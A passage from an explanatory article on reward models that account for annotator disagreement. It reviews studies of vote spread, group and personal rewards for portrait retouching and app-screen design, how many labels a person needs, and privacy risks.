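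A developer can also use the spread to choose between several candidate outputs, by subtracting a fraction of each output's standard deviation from its mean reward and picking the highest result. *Diffusion Reward Models* subtracted 0.4 standard deviations and improved accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test. Fang and colleagues also penalised spread and got answers that another reward model scored higher.

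This rule favours safe choices. Suppose strong smoothing has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and light smoothing has a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each mean gives 1.52 for strong smoothing and 1.74 for light smoothing, so light smoothing scores higher. That is sensible for a customer whose taste is unknown, but people who love porcelain skin would rarely see it.

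Zhang and colleagues used their five-way classifier to look for divisive questions in WildBench, a benchmark of real requests to chatbots, and read the 50 with the highest predicted disagreement. In 21, the dispute was about whether the chatbot should comply or refuse, and another 8 were unclear. They suggest removing such questions from general benchmarks. They didn't read a random sample for comparison, so we can't tell how much the classifier improved the search.

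There is less evidence about using the spread of opinion during training. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing disputed pairs or treating them differently, but they didn't test how this affects a chatbot. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces rewards where annotations vary, but it uses hand-crafted annotations instead of people's votes.

None of these studies tested the most cautious use of predicted spread, which is to collect more votes on the pairs where it is highest. This seems the best place to start for portraits, because a false alarm wastes only a few votes. A studio could predict the spread for 1,000 pairs, collect ten more votes on each of the top 100 and on each of 100 random pairs, and compare how evenly people split. If the splits are similar in both groups, the predicted spread is not yet good enough to decide which pairs to skip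 or how much weight to give them.

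## When do separate rewards for groups or individuals help?

A reward model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split still gives every customer the same score for a retouch. To serve the 40% in the minority, it has to predict individual customers' tastes, which requires training data that records which votes came from the same person.

Developers need to record which annotator gave each label when they collect it, because nobody can later match an anonymous vote for porcelain skin with the same annotator's other votes. A random code is enough, as long as it stays the same for each person. Peng and colleagues attached such a code to every label in their study of app screens. Most image datasets have no such codes. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, list five large preference datasets for image generators, and only Pick-a-Pic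 includes user IDs. Some text datasets happen to include usable codes. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) studies individual preferences using the annotator IDs in a dataset of Reddit summaries.

Having several people judge the same images also helps. Maerten and colleagues mention a dataset with 300,000 ratings from 3,115 users but only one rating per image. With a single rating, a low score could mean that the image is poor or that the user has unusual taste.

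### Splitting the reward

Wang and colleagues, whose study of portrait retouching supplied the rankings mentioned throughout, call their method PALATE. It adds three parts:

reward for a person = shared part + group part + personal part.

Ideal points show how this can work. Suppose that people's ideal smoothing levels average 0.5, that one group's average is 0.65, and that a member of this group has an ideal of 0.7. If her liking falls with the squared distance from her ideal, her reward for smoothing level x is −(x − 0.7)². Apart from a constant, which cancels in every comparison, this equals

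−(x − 0.5)² + 0.30x + 0.10x.

The first term is the shared reward, which peaks at the average ideal. The second term moves the peak to the group's ideal, and the third moves it to her own. The table shows what each term adds to the reward gap when she compares smoothing levels of 0.4 and 0.7.

| Part | Advantage of the heavier retouch |
|---|---|
| Shared | −0.03 |
| Group | +0.09 |
| Personal | +0.03 |
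| Total | +0.09 |

The shared reward alone would pick the wrong retouch for her, and adding the group part is enough to correct it. For someone who likes less smoothing than average, the added terms are negative, which some methods don't allow. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier method that permits only non-negative personal weights. On artificial users with opposing tastes and a single shared quality to weight, that method predicted 51% of choices correctly, compared with 89% for a version that allowed negative weights.

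In PALATE, the shared part and each group part are small neural networks. The personal part is just 128 numbers, the weights a person gives to features the shared network has already learned. Wang and colleagues subtract the group's average from these numbers during training, so the personal part holds only the person's differences from the group.

### What a single reward loses

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an error on mixed groups that no amount of data or network capacity removes. For one pair, their argument gives

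extra loss ≥ 2ρKV,

where K is the number of groups, ρ is the smallest group's share of the population, and V is the variance of the groups' vote shares. If 90% of one group and 10% of an equally large second group prefer light smoothing, V is 0.16 and the extra loss is at least 0.32. The actual figure is 0.37, because the best single prediction is 50%, with a loss of 0.69, while a model that knows the group has a loss of 0.33.

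The published theorem averages each group's vote share over many pairs before taking the variance, which weakens its lower bound on the extra loss. If both responses come from the same generator and appear in random order, every group's average is 50% and the bound falls to zero. Applying the argument to each pair separately avoids this problem.

The error is irreducible only relative to a model that knows the annotator's group. As with the accuracy ceiling, a developer can't do better for two opposed groups without knowing which one an annotator belongs to.

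Shen and colleagues also built a model with several rewards and a router that weights them according to the request. They tested it on text, and their "groups" were qualities such as clarity or humour, not people. On a test of nine qualities, a single reward scored 65.9% and their model 82.2%, but their router had also learned from examples with written descriptions of what the user wanted. When they trained on a much larger collection of preferences instead, the single reward reached 80.0% on the same test and their model 81.1%. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from the single model's limited training data.

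### Groups and individuals in portrait retouching

PALATE, from August 2026, is the most direct test for portraits. Its 25 volunteers ranked expert retouches of 1,000 portraits under five aesthetic styles. Wang and colleagues trained on 17 volunteers and 700 portraits, and used two more volunteers and 100 more portraits to choose settings. They tested on the remaining six volunteers and 200 portraits, so both the people and the faces in the test were new to the model. The test has 1,200 rankings, or 3,600 comparisons.

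| Reward | Comparisons predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 37.14% |
| EditReward, given a description of the style | 48.78% |
| PickScore | 58.06% |
| PALATE, shared part only | 71.83% |
| PALATE, shared part and wrong group | 69.92% |
| PALATE, shared part and correct group | 72.83% |
| The same, plus a personal part from 50 rankings | 72.94% |

PALATE scored 72.83%, against 58.06% for PickScore, the best of the existing models. But the shared part accounts for 13.77 of the 14.77 points between them. The shared part had learned from other volunteers' rankings of the same kind of retouch, whereas the existing models had not trained on this task. HPS v2 scored only about 37%, so reversing all its choices would have given about 63% and beaten PickScore. A model that is wrong so consistently has probably learned a different taste from the volunteers', so its low score is little evidence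 about the value of personal rewards.

Using the correct group raises accuracy by 1.00 point, or 36 of the 3,600 comparisons. Wang and colleagues emphasise the larger difference between the correct and the wrong group, which is 2.92 points with a 95% interval from 1.50 to 4.39. That is good evidence that the groups differ, but almost two thirds of the difference comes from the wrong group lowering accuracy. The model also gains more from measurements of what the retoucher changed than from the correct group. Without those measurements, its accuracy fell to 70.17%.

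Fifty rankings from a new volunteer raise accuracy by 0.11 points, or four comparisons. A simpler way of fitting the personal part lowered accuracy to 71.85%. Wang and colleagues avoided this drop by limiting the size of the personal part and shrinking it further when they had few rankings. Their interval for the gain excludes zero, but it is based on six people.

The experiments don't compare the shared part with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained once on all the votes. The shared part was trained over five rounds, in which information passed from individuals to groups, then to the shared part, and back again. The comparison would show whether this repeated training helps enough to justify the extra work. Randomly assigning the volunteers to groups reduced the full model's accuracy to 70.14%, so the groups do seem to matter during training, but this result doesn't show whether the shared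 part is better than an ordinary model.

### Whose styles were they?

Wang and colleagues don't explain how the volunteers came to have their styles, but each volunteer probably ranked under only one. The 25 volunteers produced 25,000 rankings for 1,000 portraits, or one ranking per person per portrait. Ranking under all five styles would have produced 125,000. Each volunteer also belongs to a single group in the model.

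The published results could fit either researchers assigning the styles or volunteers choosing them. If the researchers assigned them, a volunteer told to prefer soft, warm skin might have ranked portraits that way regardless of her own taste. The groups would then reflect five sets of instructions, and it wouldn't be surprising that a new volunteer's own rankings added almost nothing. If the volunteers chose styles that matched their tastes, the groups are more meaningful, and the small gain from personal rankings suggests that people within a group mostly agree.

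The 72.83% also depends on the model having the right group for each new volunteer. A real customer would have to name a style or rank a few portraits first. PALATE can choose the group that best fits those rankings, but the researchers list inferring groups from feedback as future work.

### Personal models of designers' taste

DesignPref, which Peng and colleagues published in November 2025, trains a separate model for each of its 20 designers instead of grouping them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated four app screens for each of 100 descriptions, which made 600 pairs. A later paper by Peng and colleagues describes the designers as ranging from students who had taken a design course to people with design-related jobs.

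When 13 of them explained their choices on the most evenly split pairs, they often mentioned the same features but had opposite preferences about them. On one upgrade screen, some preferred a light theme and others a dark one. On a screen for a Bible app, some liked the decorative image and others wanted a plainer layout. They also disagreed about how much information a screen should hold and how strongly it should highlight the main button. Mistakes or vague instructions wouldn't explain these differences in taste.

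Peng and colleagues then made several adapted versions of UIClip, a model that scores screen designs, and tested each on 120 held-out pairs per designer.

| Training | Labels | Correct winner | Exact label out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 0 | 55.07% | 23.97% |
| Random labels from all designers | 360 | 56.73% | 32.77% |
| All designers' labels | 7,200 | 57.45% | 41.23% |
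| One designer's own labels | 360 | 60.16% | 34.37% |

The personal models beat the pooled model by 2.71 points, or about three of each designer's 120 pairs, although the pooled model had 20 times as many labels. But those labels were 20 people's votes on the same 360 pairs, so most of the extra data reflected other people's tastes. A pooled model trained on 7,200 different pairs would have been a stronger baseline.

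The pooled model predicted the exact label, which includes the strength of the preference, more accurately than the personal models did. This is odd because a personal model should learn how often its designer chooses "much better". The personal models' thresholds may have been poorly set. If these models had kept their predicted winners but always predicted the milder label, they would have been right about 45% of the time, assuming similar accuracy on mild and strong preferences.

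General-purpose AI models gained less. GPT-5 picked the right winner 57.70% of the time with no examples, 57.62% with examples averaged over everyone, and 58.89% with eight examples from the designer's own labels.

In the later paper, combining other designers' votes predicted a new designer's choices slightly better than personal models did. The method finds similar pairs in the dataset and combines the votes of the other 19 designers on them. It was right 61.12% of the time without any labels from the new designer, whereas each personal model was trained on 360 labels.

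The new method then asks the new user a few questions and gives more weight to earlier users who would have answered the same way. Suppose one earlier user would choose light smoothing with probability 90% and another with probability 30%, and they start with equal weight. If the new user chooses light smoothing, their weights become 0.9/1.2 = 75% and 0.3/1.2 = 25%. After eight well-chosen questions, accuracy rose by 0.93 points to 62.05%.

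In a study with 12 new users, screens selected by this method won 60% of comparisons with the alternatives. Screens that an AI model selected using each user's written description of their taste won 51%. People may find it easier to show their taste than to describe it. But the study had no version that used the earlier votes without the eight answers, so we don't know how much of the advantage came from personalization.

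### Why the gains differ

PALATE gained 1.11 points from its group and personal parts together, and DesignPref gained 2.71 points from personal models. The two studies differ in at least four ways that could explain the gap.

- DesignPref tested people whose own labels had trained the model, while PALATE tested newcomers with at most 50 rankings.
- PALATE's shared part was already fairly accurate, while DesignPref's pooled model was only a little better than the pretrained one and left more errors to correct.
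- A light or dark theme is easy for a model to detect, and a designer may prefer the same one on every screen. Three expert retouches of a face differ more subtly.
- If PALATE's styles were assigned, they may have suppressed the volunteers' own tastes.

Maerten and colleagues' study of generated images supports the first explanation. They collected 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from about 200 people, with around 15 people rating each image. On pairs that people ranked differently, their model was right 61.44% of the time for people in its training data and 55.23% for new people. They compare this with 50% for guessing, which is a fair baseline if the test takes equally many votes from both sides. If every vote counts and people split 12 to 3 on a pair, a shared model could be right 80% of the time without any information about individuals.

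They also used the model to tailor images to six people. In viewers' comparisons, images tailored to their own taste had an Elo rating of 1065, images tailored to someone else's had 1038, and the original images had 1016. By the Elo formula, viewers would prefer their own version to someone else's about 54% of the time, and someone else's version to the original about 53% of the time. Roughly half of the improvement over the original images was therefore also present in images tailored to someone else.

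For text, modelling individual preferences can make almost no difference to a reward model's accuracy. Eldagla and colleagues split rewards into a shared part and personal weights for two datasets of chatbot preferences. In the dataset with more labels per person, removing the personal weights changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, even for people with more than 200 labelled pairs. The method did detect artificial differences in taste that the researchers added, but they note that it could have missed weaker preferences or ones that the network represents differently.

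They also tried to reproduce an earlier personalization method and found that its released code formatted the winning and losing answers differently, so a model could pick the winner from stray brackets and quotation marks. Accuracy fell from about 98% to 59% when they corrected the formatting.

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, describes the evidence for personal rewards as mixed and asks when they can be learned efficiently. Kang assumes that people give different weights to the same underlying qualities, and shows that learning is efficient only if the people in the data differ enough to reveal every quality that could change someone's best option. A studio whose annotators all care about smoothing and ignore skin tone will struggle to serve a customer who cares about skin tone, however many labels those annotators provide.

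### How many labels does one person need?

Suppose we want to estimate how often a customer prefers light smoothing, and the average across all customers is 50%. We can use either this population average or the average of her own n choices. If customers' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the mean squared error is 0.01 for the population average and 0.24/n for her own average. Her own average is therefore more accurate only when she has made more than 24 choices. If the standard deviation is 30 points, two choices are enough.

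Combining the two is better than using either alone. In the first case, the best weight for her own average is n/(n + 24), where n is the number of choices she has made, so with eight choices her average gets a weight of 25%. PALATE's shrinkage follows the same logic. Eldagla and colleagues found that when the personal part was too free, fitting it to five pairs from a new person lowered accuracy by 1.24 points.

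Learning fewer parameters per person also helps. *Personalize at Test Time* keeps several existing image rewards fixed and learns only each user's weights on them. It predicted about 90% of held-out choices for artificial users, but those users' tastes were weighted sums of the same rewards, so the method could represent them exactly. A real user might care about something none of the rewards measures.

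### Privacy and fixed tastes

The data needed for personal rewards can identify people even without their names. On average, two people in DesignPref agreed on about 374 of the 600 pairs. If someone judged the same pairs again and repeated 75% of their choices, they would match their earlier record on 450. These figures would typically vary by only about 12 by chance, so anyone who had both sets of choices could tell that they came from the same person. Maerten and colleagues' model also uses age, gender and nationality, which makes identification easier.

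A developer can reduce the risk by storing the link between codes and names separately, and by collecting personal details only if they improve predictions. PALATE's personal part is 512 bytes, so an app could store it on the customer's phone instead of a central server.

Grouping people by personal details can also give worse results to those who differ from their group's average. When Maerten and colleagues tailored images to age groups, the versions for younger people had more saturated colours. That may suit the average young person, but a 20-year-old who likes muted colours would get a worse result than from a model that ignored her age. Groups based on people's choices avoid this, provided that people can change groups.

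Personal rewards could also lock in a customer's early taste. Suppose she picks strong smoothing twice and the app then shows her only strongly smoothed portraits. She can now choose only among heavy retouches, so the app will never learn that she has come to prefer visible pores. None of these studies followed people long enough to measure this. Occasionally showing a retouch outside the predicted range would let her correct the model, though she would also see some portraits she doesn't like.

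Before building group or personal rewards, a retouching company could check whether its annotators' repeat rate is clearly above their agreement rate. If it isn't, the annotators have few lasting differences for these rewards to learn. If annotators differ a lot, but mostly about smoothing, a slider would let customers set the amount themselves without a personal reward model.
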